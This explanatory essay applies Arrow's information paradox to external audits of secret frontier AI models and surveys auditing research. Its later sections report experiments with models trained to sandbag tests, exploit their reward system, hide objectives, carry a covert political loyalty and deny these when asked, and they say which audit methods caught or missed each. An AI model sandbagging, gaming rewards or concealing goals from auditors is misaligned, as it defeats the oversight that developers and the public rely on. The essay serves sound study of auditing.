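# How auditors can evaluate secret AI models: the disclosure problem and ways around it

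## What is the disclosure problem, and how does it arise in an audit?

The disclosure problem is that a buyer cannot tell what secret information is worth before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay for it after seeing it. Kenneth Arrow (1962) described this briefly in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, an essay on why competitive markets spend too little on research, and economists often call it Arrow's information paradox. A version of the problem now arises when outsiders audit AI models. Auditors need to look inside a model that its developer keeps secret, and the developer fears they might take its secrets with them. The public then has to decide how far to believe findings based on evidence it may not be allowed to see.

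### A secret process for sale

Suppose a chemist has found a way to make a common dye at half the usual cost. She has no factory, so she offers the process to a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making the dye. The process is worth $5 million a year to the manufacturer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the manufacturer asks to see it before paying. If the chemist refuses, the manufacturer has only her word that it works. If she explains the temperatures and the catalyst, the manufacturer's engineers can use them at their own plant. In Arrow's words, the value of information to a purchaser "is not known until he has the information", and by then he has acquired it without paying.

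The disclosure problem arises because information costs almost nothing to copy and cannot be handed back. A single buyer can therefore break the seller's monopoly. The engineers cannot return the recipe the way a customer returns a car after a test drive. Arrow (1973) added in a lecture, *Information and Economic Behavior*, that a person who passes information on still has it, so a buyer can resell it cheaply.

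Legal rights help up to a point. A chemist with a patent can show her process to anyone and sue those who use it without paying, and Arrow accepted that the paradox disappears where the seller keeps enforceable rights over use. But he doubted that the law could ever secure such rights completely, because using information productively reveals some of it, employees take it with them when they change firms, and one item of information is hard to separate from similar ones. He was most pessimistic about knowledge whose main use is further research. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. A rival who hears of the result and starts testing chemically related metals has profited from the discovery, yet patent law would have to be impossibly subtle to make him pay. Much of what an AI company wants to hide is knowledge of this kind, such as which line of research succeeded and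 which to skip.

Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information before buying it might value it at the average value of similar information in the past. If one in five processes offered to the dye manufacturer has worked, the manufacturer will value the next one at a fifth of $5 million, or $1 million a year. That is $4 million too little for a process that works and $1 million too much for one that does not. Sellers have since found better solutions, such as revealing a secret in stages, but relying on averages matters for audits too, because the public often has little else to judge by.

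### What an AI developer keeps secret

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Developers train such a model by adjusting its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers or more, until it produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards with further training.

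Know-how is what the developer knows about building models, including training methods, the model's architecture, and the results of experiments, even failed ones. It is harder to guard than weights. Weights fill a very large file, and a company can guard the places where a file might leave, but a person can remember know-how and take it elsewhere. Know-how is also valuable. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that improvements in method halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns a new method early saves a significant amount of money.

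Both weights and know-how can qualify as trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) point out in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* that these conditions show only that the firm values its secrecy, not whether the secret benefits or harms the rest of society. The holder can share a trade secret with a few people in confidence and keep the protection, but loses it if the secret is widely published.

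An audit is an outside body's check of a developer's claims about a model or about the company's practices, based on non-public information. Access to that information matters because, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, which seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company held back a bad result. They argue that publishing everything would not solve the problem, since many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reasons similarly in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It writes that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives selected evaluators deep access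 and has them share evidence and conclusions.

### From the sale to the audit

In a hypothetical audit, a developer has trained a new model but not yet released it, and says the model cannot give serious help with a dangerous task, such as making a chemical weapon. The auditor has 500 secret questions about that task and wants to test the model on them. The auditor also wants to check the model's internals (its weights and the signals that pass through it as it works) and its training record, which lists the data and methods used to train it.

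The auditor wants more than the test score because a score can be hard to interpret on its own. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that its safeguards made it refuse, and testing a version without safeguards would help the auditor tell which. The training record also affects how any score should be interpreted. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that drew a unicorn in TikZ, a specialised drawing language. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many animal drawings in TikZ, as it may have.

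As in the dye example, the developer, like the chemist, makes a claim about something secret, and the auditor, like the manufacturer, cannot judge the claim without seeing the secret. Once the auditor has read how the developer trained its model, that disclosure cannot be undone. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using two sets, where *P* is everything the developer wants to keep from the auditor and *R* is everything the auditor needs from the developer. A privacy problem exists when the sets overlap (*P* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅). In the invented case, the overlap includes the weights, the internal signals and most of the training record. Some of what the auditor needs falls outside the overlap. For example, the auditor must know which version of the model it is testing, and an arbitrary identification number could establish that without revealing anything about how the model works. The auditor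 also has secrets, most importantly its 500 questions, so the conflict can run in the other direction too.

The analogy breaks down because the manufacturer needs the process itself to make dye, while the auditor only needs to know whether the developer's claim is true. The auditor isn't building a model, so once it knows, it has no further use for the weights and training methods. There is therefore little risk of unpaid use, the danger in Arrow's sale. The danger is instead that a thief copies the weights from the auditor's computers, or that a member of the auditor's staff takes a job with a competitor and brings the training methods along. Even much shallower access leaks some information. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much? (2026)*, outsiders who send requests to a model through an ordinary programming interface, as paying customers do, can work out some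 of its characteristics, extract pieces of its training data, and use its answers to train an imitation.

This difference makes the auditor's problem easier than the manufacturer's, at least in principle. The manufacturer wants to buy the secret itself, so nobody can give it what it wants without revealing the secret. The auditor only wants a fact about the secret, such as whether a claim holds, and that fact can be stated in a few words even when the model's weights are hundreds of billions of numbers. Confidentiality agreements, controlled interfaces and cryptographic proofs are all attempts to release that fact while keeping the model secret.

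In other ways the audit is harder, because a developer may prefer that nobody discover what its model can do, whereas a chemist with a good process wants the manufacturer to discover how good it is. Buccafusco and colleagues study this situation in other industries, where journalists, watchdog groups and criminal defendants ask to see a company's secrets. One of their examples is a music streaming service whose secret algorithm may simply match songs to listeners' moods or may quietly steer listeners away from independent artists. The company will claim secrecy in the same terms either way. It gains at least as much from hiding evidence of wrongdoing as from hiding an honest innovation, so an outsider can infer very little from its refusal to disclose. Somebody has to examine the secret to learn whether it deserves protection, and a judge or an agency often lacks the staff and expertise.

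They also argue that partial disclosure, which often satisfies a buyer, may not satisfy a watchdog, who has to know how the whole algorithm treats different inputs. This is a bigger problem in the invented case because the developer claims that the model cannot help. A few good batches of dye are strong evidence for the chemist's claim, but a few hundred failed answers are much weaker evidence for the developer's, since the next question, or a cleverer way of asking, might succeed.

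The comparison with watchdogs overstates the hostility between auditors and developers. AI auditors mostly work by agreement, whereas a watchdog usually arrives uninvited and hopes to publish what it finds. A developer with a safe model also gains from a favourable verdict that people believe. But Bucknall and colleagues observe that where evaluations are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse without consequence, which leaves the evaluator little power to insist on access.

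### The public as the next buyer

Suppose the auditor in the invented case gets everything it asked for, leaks nothing, and announces that the developer's claim holds. Customers, insurers and legislators now face a difficulty much like the manufacturer's. The announcement's worth depends on evidence they cannot examine, and publishing that evidence would reveal the developer's secrets to everyone. This already happens. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

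An outsider who cannot see the evidence can do what the dye manufacturer did and go by the average. If similar audits have usually been right, the outsider has some reason to believe the new verdict. The drawback is also the same: a careful auditor and a careless one can publish identical sentences, so the outsider will trust the careful one too little and the careless one too much.

Other fields have the same problem. Arrow remarked in his 1973 lecture that every profession owes its economic role to the fact that its members know more than their clients. A patient pays a doctor for knowing more, and so has little protection against a doctor who recommends needless treatment. Arrow thought it was probably no coincidence that professions have such strong ethical codes. Auditors in many industries read confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. Brundage and colleagues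 argue that the same could work for AI, provided auditors follow strict rules on independence and openly declare their financial ties.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI is ready for this. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk, the risk that people lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems, nascent at best. Developers seldom make claims precise enough to verify or refute, and it is hard to tell whether a good score on a safety benchmark reflects a safer model or one that has learned to do well on benchmarks. An audit verdict then rests largely on the auditor's judgement, and she does not think safety standards can develop from judgements that nobody else can inspect. Her objection is strongest for broad claims, such as that a model will never act against its developer's wishes, and weaker for the claim in the invented case. Two competent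 auditors with the same 500 questions should get similar scores, though they might disagree about what score amounts to "serious help".

The verdict of a credible audit is still useful because it gives insurers and regulators something they can observe. Arrow's lecture describes the economist Roy Radner's principle that two parties can make a contract depend on a condition only if both can observe whether it holds. An insurer cannot sensibly write a policy that depends on a fact only the developer knows, and a regulator has much the same problem enforcing a rule about such a fact.

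### Four tests for any arrangement

We can compare ways of running an audit by asking what the auditor learns, what leaks in each direction, whom each side must trust, and what remains untestable even if everyone behaves well. In one of the two crudest arrangements for the invented case, the auditor sends its questions to the developer, which runs the test and reports the score. In the other, the developer gives the auditor a complete copy of the model and its training record, and the auditor does the testing on its own computers.

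| | Developer runs the test | Auditor receives a full copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor learns | A score, with no view of how it came about | How the model answers, how it works inside, and what the training record contains |
| What leaks | All 500 questions reach the developer; little about the model reaches the auditor | The weights and much know-how reach the auditor; the questions stay private |
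| Whom each side must trust | The auditor trusts the developer to test the right model, report honestly and keep the questions out of later training | The developer trusts every person and computer at the auditor that handles the copy |
| What stays untestable | Whether the score is genuine, and anything that depends on the internals or the training record | Whether the training record is complete, whether the public later gets the same model, and whether some untried question would have drawn out the dangerous help |

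## How do sellers of secret information prove its worth?

People sell secret information every day despite the disclosure problem. *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information* (Leppälä, 2013) lists news, weather forecasts, financial information and professional knowledge as examples of information that people sell without enforceable property rights. Economists have worked out several ways for such sales to succeed, and companies that license technology use some of them. Most of these methods require a buyer who pays and then keeps the secret. An auditor pays nothing for what it sees and has to publish a verdict, so a method that works in a sale may fail in an audit.

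### Revealing everything to one buyer

The economists James Anton and Dennis Yao have given two of the most direct answers to Arrow. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) summarises their 1994 model, in which an inventor with no legal rights to her idea tells one buyer everything and still earns money from it, because she could also tell one of the buyer's rivals.

Suppose the chemist from the dye example faces two competing manufacturers. Her process is worth $5 million a year to a firm that has it alone, but only $2 million to each firm if both have it, because competition lowers the price of dye. She explains the process to the first manufacturer for free. Its engineers can now see that the process works, and they could use it without paying her. But the second manufacturer would pay up to $2 million for the same explanation, and the first would then lose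 $3 million. The first manufacturer's best option is therefore to pay her roughly $2 million not to tell the second.

Anton and Yao call this the blackmail model. The inventor's threat to tell the rival is credible because she would profit from carrying it out whenever the first firm offers her less than about what one of two competing firms would earn. The method works even for an inventor with almost no money of her own, provided the buyers compete and a contract can refer to their profits.

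Threatening to tell a rival doesn't help a developer facing an auditor, because the auditor sells no competing product and so loses nothing if a rival learns the secret. Once the developer has explained its training methods, the developer faces that threat instead, since the auditor could tell the developer's rivals.

### Revealing part to sell the rest

Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, analyse an inventor who gives away part of an idea to show how good the rest is, and also risks some of her own money.

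Suppose two manufacturers are each trying to develop a new dye. A firm that succeeds alone earns $10 million. A firm that fails earns nothing, and if both succeed, competition wipes out their profits. Without the chemist's help, each firm has a 20% chance of success. Her full know-how would raise a firm's chance to 60%, but the firms can't tell whether she knows anything useful. She has $1 million to pledge as a bond.

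The seller first gives both firms enough know-how to raise their chances of success from 20% to 40%. They infer from the size of this gift that her full know-how would raise those chances to 60%, and they bid for the rest. The winning firm promises to pay her $7.33 million if it alone succeeds, and she promises to pay it her $1 million otherwise. She then tells the winner everything. The winner now has a 60% chance of succeeding and the other firm has a 60% chance of failing, so the winner succeeds alone 36% of the time. Her expected income is 0.36 × $7.33 million − 0.64 × $1 million, or $2 million.

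The firms can trust the signal because a chemist would earn no more by bluffing than by being honest. A chemist whose full know-how is worth only 40% could give all of it away, pose as the better chemist and win the same contract. But she would have nothing left to teach the winner, whose chance of being the only firm to succeed would be 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. Her expected income would be 0.24 × $7.33 million − 0.76 × $1 million, or $1 million. She could earn the same amount honestly by revealing know-how worth 30% and selling the rest. A chemist who knows even less could not disclose enough to bluff.

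In general, let Π be the prize, L the bond, α a firm's own chance of success and θ its chance with the chemist's full know-how. She reveals enough to bring both firms to r = L/Π + (1 − L/αΠ)θ, and expects to earn L(θ − α)/α. The size of the bond matters a great deal:

| Chemist's bond | Each firm's chance after her free disclosure | Her expected income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% (she gives everything away) | $0 |
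| $0.5 million | 50% | $1 million |
| $1 million | 40% | $2 million |
| $2 million | 20% (she gives nothing away) | $4 million |

The signal works because Anton and Yao assume that anyone who knows more also knows everything a less knowledgeable person knows. A large disclosure therefore proves that the seller knows at least that much. Evidence of safety doesn't accumulate this way. A developer could show an auditor exactly how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model could make a chemical weapon once somebody removed that training. The bond is more useful to an audit than the partial disclosure.

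### Staking money on the result

The chemist's bond works much like a warranty, which is a seller's promise to pay if her claim proves false. A warranty costs an honest seller little and a dishonest one a lot, so offering it is evidence of honesty. It is worth something only if the seller can afford to pay and a court can tell that the claim failed. If the warranty covers the outcome, the buyer also doesn't have to prove that the seller lied, which can be hard. Leppälä assumes that even a buyer who knows the information was wrong cannot show a court whether the seller was dishonest or mistaken.

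A royalty goes further, because the seller need not reveal anything before the contract. The manufacturer promises the chemist a quarter of any profit, she explains the process, and she earns nothing if it fails. But the manufacturer might have succeeded without her. In the example above, a firm working alone has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of being the only one to succeed, so a chemist who knows nothing would still expect to collect $400,000, and the offer attracts people with nothing to sell. Anton and Yao conclude that such contracts pay poorly when many sellers are worthless and an honest one has little money to stake.

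An auditor doesn't pay the developer, so the developer can't make payment conditional on its claim being true. Tying the auditor's own fee to its verdict would make matters worse, because the auditor would then have a reason to prefer one verdict. But the developer could post a public bond that it would lose if anyone showed that its claim was false. Posting the bond would reveal nothing about the weights. A bond would suit a claim that somebody can easily check later, such as that the model on sale is the one the auditor tested. It would suit the claim about chemical weapons much less well, because the clearest proof that the claim was false might be an attack, and the damage could exceed anything the developer could pay.

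### Reputation and intermediaries

Where nobody can stake enough money, buyers rely on what they know about the seller. Leppälä breaks the price of undisclosed information into three factors: what the knowledge would be worth to the buyer, the chance that the seller really has it, and the chance that she will pass it on honestly. If a working process is worth $5 million, the chemist has an 80% chance of having one, and she is 90% likely to hand it over faithfully, a buyer should pay up to $5 million × 0.8 × 0.9, or $3.6 million. The buyer can estimate all three without seeing the recipe. A description such as "a way to make this dye at half the cost" is enough to estimate the value, and the seller's research spending, qualifications and past dealings help the buyer estimate the two probabilities.

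Licensing negotiations combine reputation with disclosure in stages. *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* (Burstein, 2012) describes how small biotechnology firms offer new compounds to large drug companies, based on interviews with the chief executive and general counsel of one such firm near Boston. The firm first gives an informal talk on what disease the compound might treat and how it acts in the body. After the companies sign a confidentiality agreement, it shares more data on how well the compound works. Once they have outlined a deal, it hands over the raw data, including toxicity data. It usually reveals the chemical structure only when they negotiate the final contract, though a few people or an independent "clean team" may see it earlier.

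Patents give the compound little effective protection at this stage, because competitors may be able to design around them. Burstein argues that the firm is safe mainly because a drug company that stole the compound would start years behind the firm that discovered it and would lose future deals. Only a few companies can run large clinical trials, and they compete for compounds from the same small firms. Companies almost never sue over the confidentiality agreements, which serve mostly to show the industry that two firms now owe each other more care.

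The order of these disclosures would frustrate a safety auditor. The biotechnology firm can withhold its toxicity data for a long time because its partner cares first about whether the drug works. The auditor needs the equivalent of the toxicity data, and the developer has no prospect of a contract to induce it to disclose the rest. Relying on reputation would work better, since developers would soon refuse access to an auditor that leaked. But an auditor that relies on developers for its next job may fear that a harsh verdict would lose it that job as surely as a leak. The drug company doesn't face this conflict because nobody expects it to publish an opinion of every compound it sees.

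An intermediary can also examine the secret on the buyer's behalf. Anton and Yao note that a venture capitalist can judge an idea and is less tempted to steal it than a manufacturer would be. They also describe a model by Bruno Biais and Enrico Perotti (2003) in which an idea is worth pursuing only if two experts both approve of it. An expert who wanted to steal the idea would still need the other's opinion, but asking for it would suggest that the first expert thought well of the idea, and the second could then steal it. Some researchers have suggested using AI agents as intermediaries, since their operator can delete them after they have read the secret.

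Using an intermediary is the answer that best carries over to audits, because an auditor already examines the secret on behalf of a public that cannot. An auditor that builds no models has as little use for stolen know-how as a venture capitalist does. But an auditor only signs its name, while a venture capitalist invests in the ideas it likes, and others can treat that investment as evidence of sincerity.

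### When silence counts as bad news

Buyers can also learn from what a seller chooses not to show. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if a seller can prove the quality of her goods at no cost, and buyers know that she can, they will take silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose five chemists have processes worth $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million a year, and a trusted laboratory will certify the value of each process free, without revealing the recipe. If all five stay silent, a manufacturer will offer each the average, $3 million. The two chemists with the best processes do better by showing their certificates. The average for the other three is then $2 million, so the chemist with the $3 million process shows hers too. The chemist with the $2 million process then does the same, and this sequence, which economists call unravelling, leaves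 only the chemist with the $1 million process silent.

Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, list things that economists have found can prevent unravelling. Buyers may not know whether the seller has any information to disclose, disclosure may be costly, or the audience may be unable to take in everything relevant. In the example, a cost of $1.7 million per certificate would be enough to stop the unravelling. The chemist with the $5 million process would still pay it, since she would keep $3.3 million. The chemist with the $4 million process would keep only $2.3 million, less than the $2.5 million average for the four silent chemists, so she would stay silent.

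Unravelling requires no payment from the audience and works through publication, so in principle it suits an audit well. If an audit were cheap and leaked nothing, a developer that refused one would seem to expect failure. At present, even a developer with a safe model has a reason to refuse, because letting an auditor in puts its know-how at risk, so outsiders can infer little when a company pleads secrecy. An arrangement that leaks less would therefore help even with developers that turn it down, because outsiders could infer more from their refusal.

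A developer can also honestly have nothing to disclose if it never runs the test. Compulsory disclosure doesn't fully solve this, because a company that must publish whatever it finds may do less testing. Pavan and Tirole find that a duty to disclose is always best for information that people get without effort, but only under strong conditions for information they have to seek out. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to a duty on sellers, which is socially desirable in his model, though buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent to have enough reason to look for useful information. Whatever the law requires, a developer has a reason to test a dangerous model if it can repair it, but much less reason if it would have to abandon it.

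### The patent bargain

To get a patent, an inventor publishes how her invention works, and in return the state lets her stop others from using it for a limited time. That right makes it safe for her to show the invention to buyers. Spulber (2014), in *How Patents Provide the Foundation of the Market for Inventions*, argues that patents also make inventions easier to certify, divide and transfer.

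Many inventors seem happy to disclose their inventions in exchange for patent protection. Georgia Tech's *Inventors choose to reveal their secret sauce before patent approval* reports a study of nearly 2 million American patents, which found that since 2000 most inventors who had the choice disclosed their inventions before patent approval. But everyone in that study had already decided to seek a patent, so it provides little evidence about inventors who prefer secrecy. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) predicts that where legal protection is limited, inventors will protect their largest advances mainly by secrecy.

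In an audit, a patent would have an advantage over the other answers because it requires neither payment by the auditor nor silence afterwards. But patents are poorly suited to what AI developers most want to protect. Publishing a model's weights would give the model to everyone, including people who want a chemical weapon and do not fear a patent suit. A patent on the exact weights would also be easy to avoid, because a little further training changes them. Patent law lets inventors deposit a sample of a living organism that words cannot adequately describe, but depositing a sample of a model would mean handing over the model itself.

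Patents suit know-how little better. A patent takes years to obtain, and by then better training methods may well have replaced the one it covers. A list of failed experiments saves a rival money, but it can't be patented because it isn't an invention. Patents are also hard to enforce when nobody can see the copying. Burstein contrasts products that reveal how they work, such as a paper clip, with products that do not, such as Coca-Cola. A rival trains its model in its own data centre, and the finished model, like Coca-Cola, seldom reveals which methods were used to make it.

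### How serious is the paradox?

Scholars disagree about how much trouble Arrow's paradox causes in practice. The legal scholar Oskar Liivak describes Arrow's essay as a foundation of the theory that patents are needed as incentives, because readers took it to show that markets alone could not solve the problem. If those readers were right, information without legal protection should rarely sell.

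Burstein replies that this picture artificially treats information as something a seller must reveal whole and anyone can then use. Much knowledge is hard to transfer even when the seller wants to. One biotechnology entrepreneur he interviewed said he lets possible partners tour his laboratory freely, because they can't use a research tool without his scientists even after watching it work. Burstein concludes that intellectual property is one solution among several and should not be the default. He draws his examples from existing research and a small number of interviews to show that the alternatives exist, and does not claim to measure how common they are. Leppälä also thinks Arrow described a special case, which arises when nobody can describe the information without revealing it. A string of digits such as 01100010 is the purest example, and some business ideas and screenplays come close.

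Joshua Gans and Scott Stern are less optimistic. As Leppälä reports, they argue that the conditions for an efficient market in ideas can be very demanding. They also observe that a property right only removes the seller's reason for not disclosing an idea, and does not make an undisclosed idea easier to value.

Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, gives trade secret law a large role. It covers knowledge that patents do not, and protection is immediate. It can also spare companies the expense of guarding themselves. In one of his cases, someone photographed a half-built DuPont chemical plant from the air, and in 1970 a court held this improper because a roof over the construction site would have been enormously expensive. Robert Bone contends that ordinary contract and tort law could provide most of the same protection. Lemley responds that a contract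 binds only the people who made it, whereas trade secret law can also reach strangers. That matters in an audit because the developer's worst fear may be a thief who breaks into the auditor's computers and has signed no contract. The auditor can also publish its conclusion without ending the protection, as long as it doesn't reveal the secret.

Leppälä's version of the problem fits the public's position fairly well. People who read an audit of the chemical-weapons claim know what question they want answered, so they can judge the value of the answer without seeing the weights. They cannot easily judge whether the auditor was competent to find it and honest in reporting it. If they see an 80% chance that the auditor was competent and a 90% chance that the auditor was honest, they should give the verdict a 72% chance of being both well founded and sincere. A patent or a trade secret right does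 not raise either probability.

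## How much more can an auditor find with deeper access?

The value of deeper access depends on what the auditor wants to know. A model's outputs can prove that it has a dangerous ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one or that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In experiments so far, permission to train the model or read its training data has looked more useful than tools for examining its internal signals, which have helped auditors in some cases and misled them in others.

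### Matching access to the question

Researchers usually describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and sees only what it writes. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can view everything inside the model or run computations on it.

In the invented audit, the 500 questions about chemical weapons need only black-box access. If the model gives seriously useful answers, the developer's claim is false and the auditor doesn't need to look inside. If it doesn't, the auditor can test a version without safeguards. This is still black-box access, because the auditor only reads the answers. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that no prompt has revealed.

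Some questions are about the developer more than the model. An auditor who suspects that the developer ran a test five times and reported only the best result needs the test records. To learn whether managers followed their own rules before a release, the auditor needs records of their decisions and interviews with staff.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to examine more than a model's outputs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, summarises the paper as concluding that rigorous evaluation of the most dangerous systems likely requires white-box techniques. One reason is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs, and so will probably miss a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase. Casper also co-wrote two papers from January 2026 that propose scales based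 on this argument.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level sets how deeply auditors can access the model and how much information and time they get.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What the evaluator can do |
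|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning from several versions, including some without safeguards | Topics covered in training, the model's standing instructions, statements about the developer's own tests, details of safeguards; at least 20 working days | Find obvious dangers and give basic assurance |
| AL2 | As AL1, plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and control over how the model picks words | As AL1, plus the methods behind the developer's tests and more detail on how the model will run; at least 20 working days | Draw out hidden abilities and put targeted pressure on safeguards |
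| AL3 | As AL2, plus all internal signals and custom forms of training | As AL2, plus the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports; more than 20 working days | Test the limits of the model's abilities and check the developer's reported results |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the three levels are an attempt at a definition. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the code and consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Evaluators often had too little time even for AL1. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, for example, had about a week.

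Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, AI Assurance Levels, which measures how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. It covers the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Typical audit | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks or months with outputs, word probabilities and some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
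| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months with grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews | Careless safety work; favourable results picked from many | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
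| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks of hardware and records by independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

For the chemical-weapons claim, an AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence of serious help. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated some of the developer's own tests and confirmed that the model on sale was the one it examined. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the first audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Neither was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, but they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

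The levels on the two scales don't correspond exactly. For example, auditors first get word probabilities at AAL-1 on one scale and at AL2 on the other. An auditor could even have AL3 access to a model and still deserve little confidence if it had only the developer's word that customers would get the same model.

### Searching for planted secrets

Researchers can measure what access adds by planting a secret in a model and asking auditors to find it. Unlike in a real audit, somebody knows the right answer. In an early contest of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting the system that scored it during training, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with differing access and tools. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench*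 (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Asking the model about its objective did not work under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, which break internal signals into features that people can interpret, could help to recover it. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners ran a harder contest on detecting sandbagging, which is when a model does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests and three were honest, but two of the honest models had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal signals, but it could not train the models. It judged one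 of the five correctly, suspected all three honest models, and named one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit for release.

The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It still judged only two of the five models correctly, but fine-tuning exposed the sandbagger that it had cleared. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked answer restored full performance on a task, and later analysis showed that this worked on both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught the other sandbagger too with enough time to run the method on every test.

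Fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less in the invented audit, where the auditor wants to know what the model can do. A high score after fine-tuning shows this whether or not the model had been holding back. The result may not carry over fully, because the researchers had trained their models to underperform unless a password was present, and such models may be unusually easy to restore to full performance.

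Training data can also reveal things that outputs do not. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in rare circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. They tried five ways of questioning the models. None revealed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best method worked in only 17% of attempts. An automated auditing agent did no better without that knowledge. But a monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the total, although it made more mistakes as the share fell.

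Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box tools, so their experiment provides evidence for giving auditors access to training data but little evidence about access to internal signals. They also assume that the auditor receives all the data, but a developer that planted a loyalty on purpose could leave out the incriminating examples.

### What tools for looking inside add

The largest comparison of auditing tools so far found mixed results for white-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring one country's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses at the behaviour.

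With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used only the model's outputs, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many different opening passages, and the model under audit continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. An ordinary chat window does not allow this, so even a black-box auditor may need special permission from the developer.

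White-box tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They raised average success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest models. With steering, a tool that alters a model's internal signals to make it more honest, overall success fell to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

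The investigator agent was part of the problem. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features closely related to the hidden behaviour, cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and they expect more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when looking inside a model is worthwhile. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models gave true explanations of their rule, some gave none, and others gave confident but false ones. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were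 false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each input affects the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit.

They also proved a limit on what any such tool can add. Let *D* be the questions and answers that the auditor has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *X* a new question, *Y* the model's answer to it, and *W* the reading from a white-box tool. If Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

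0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

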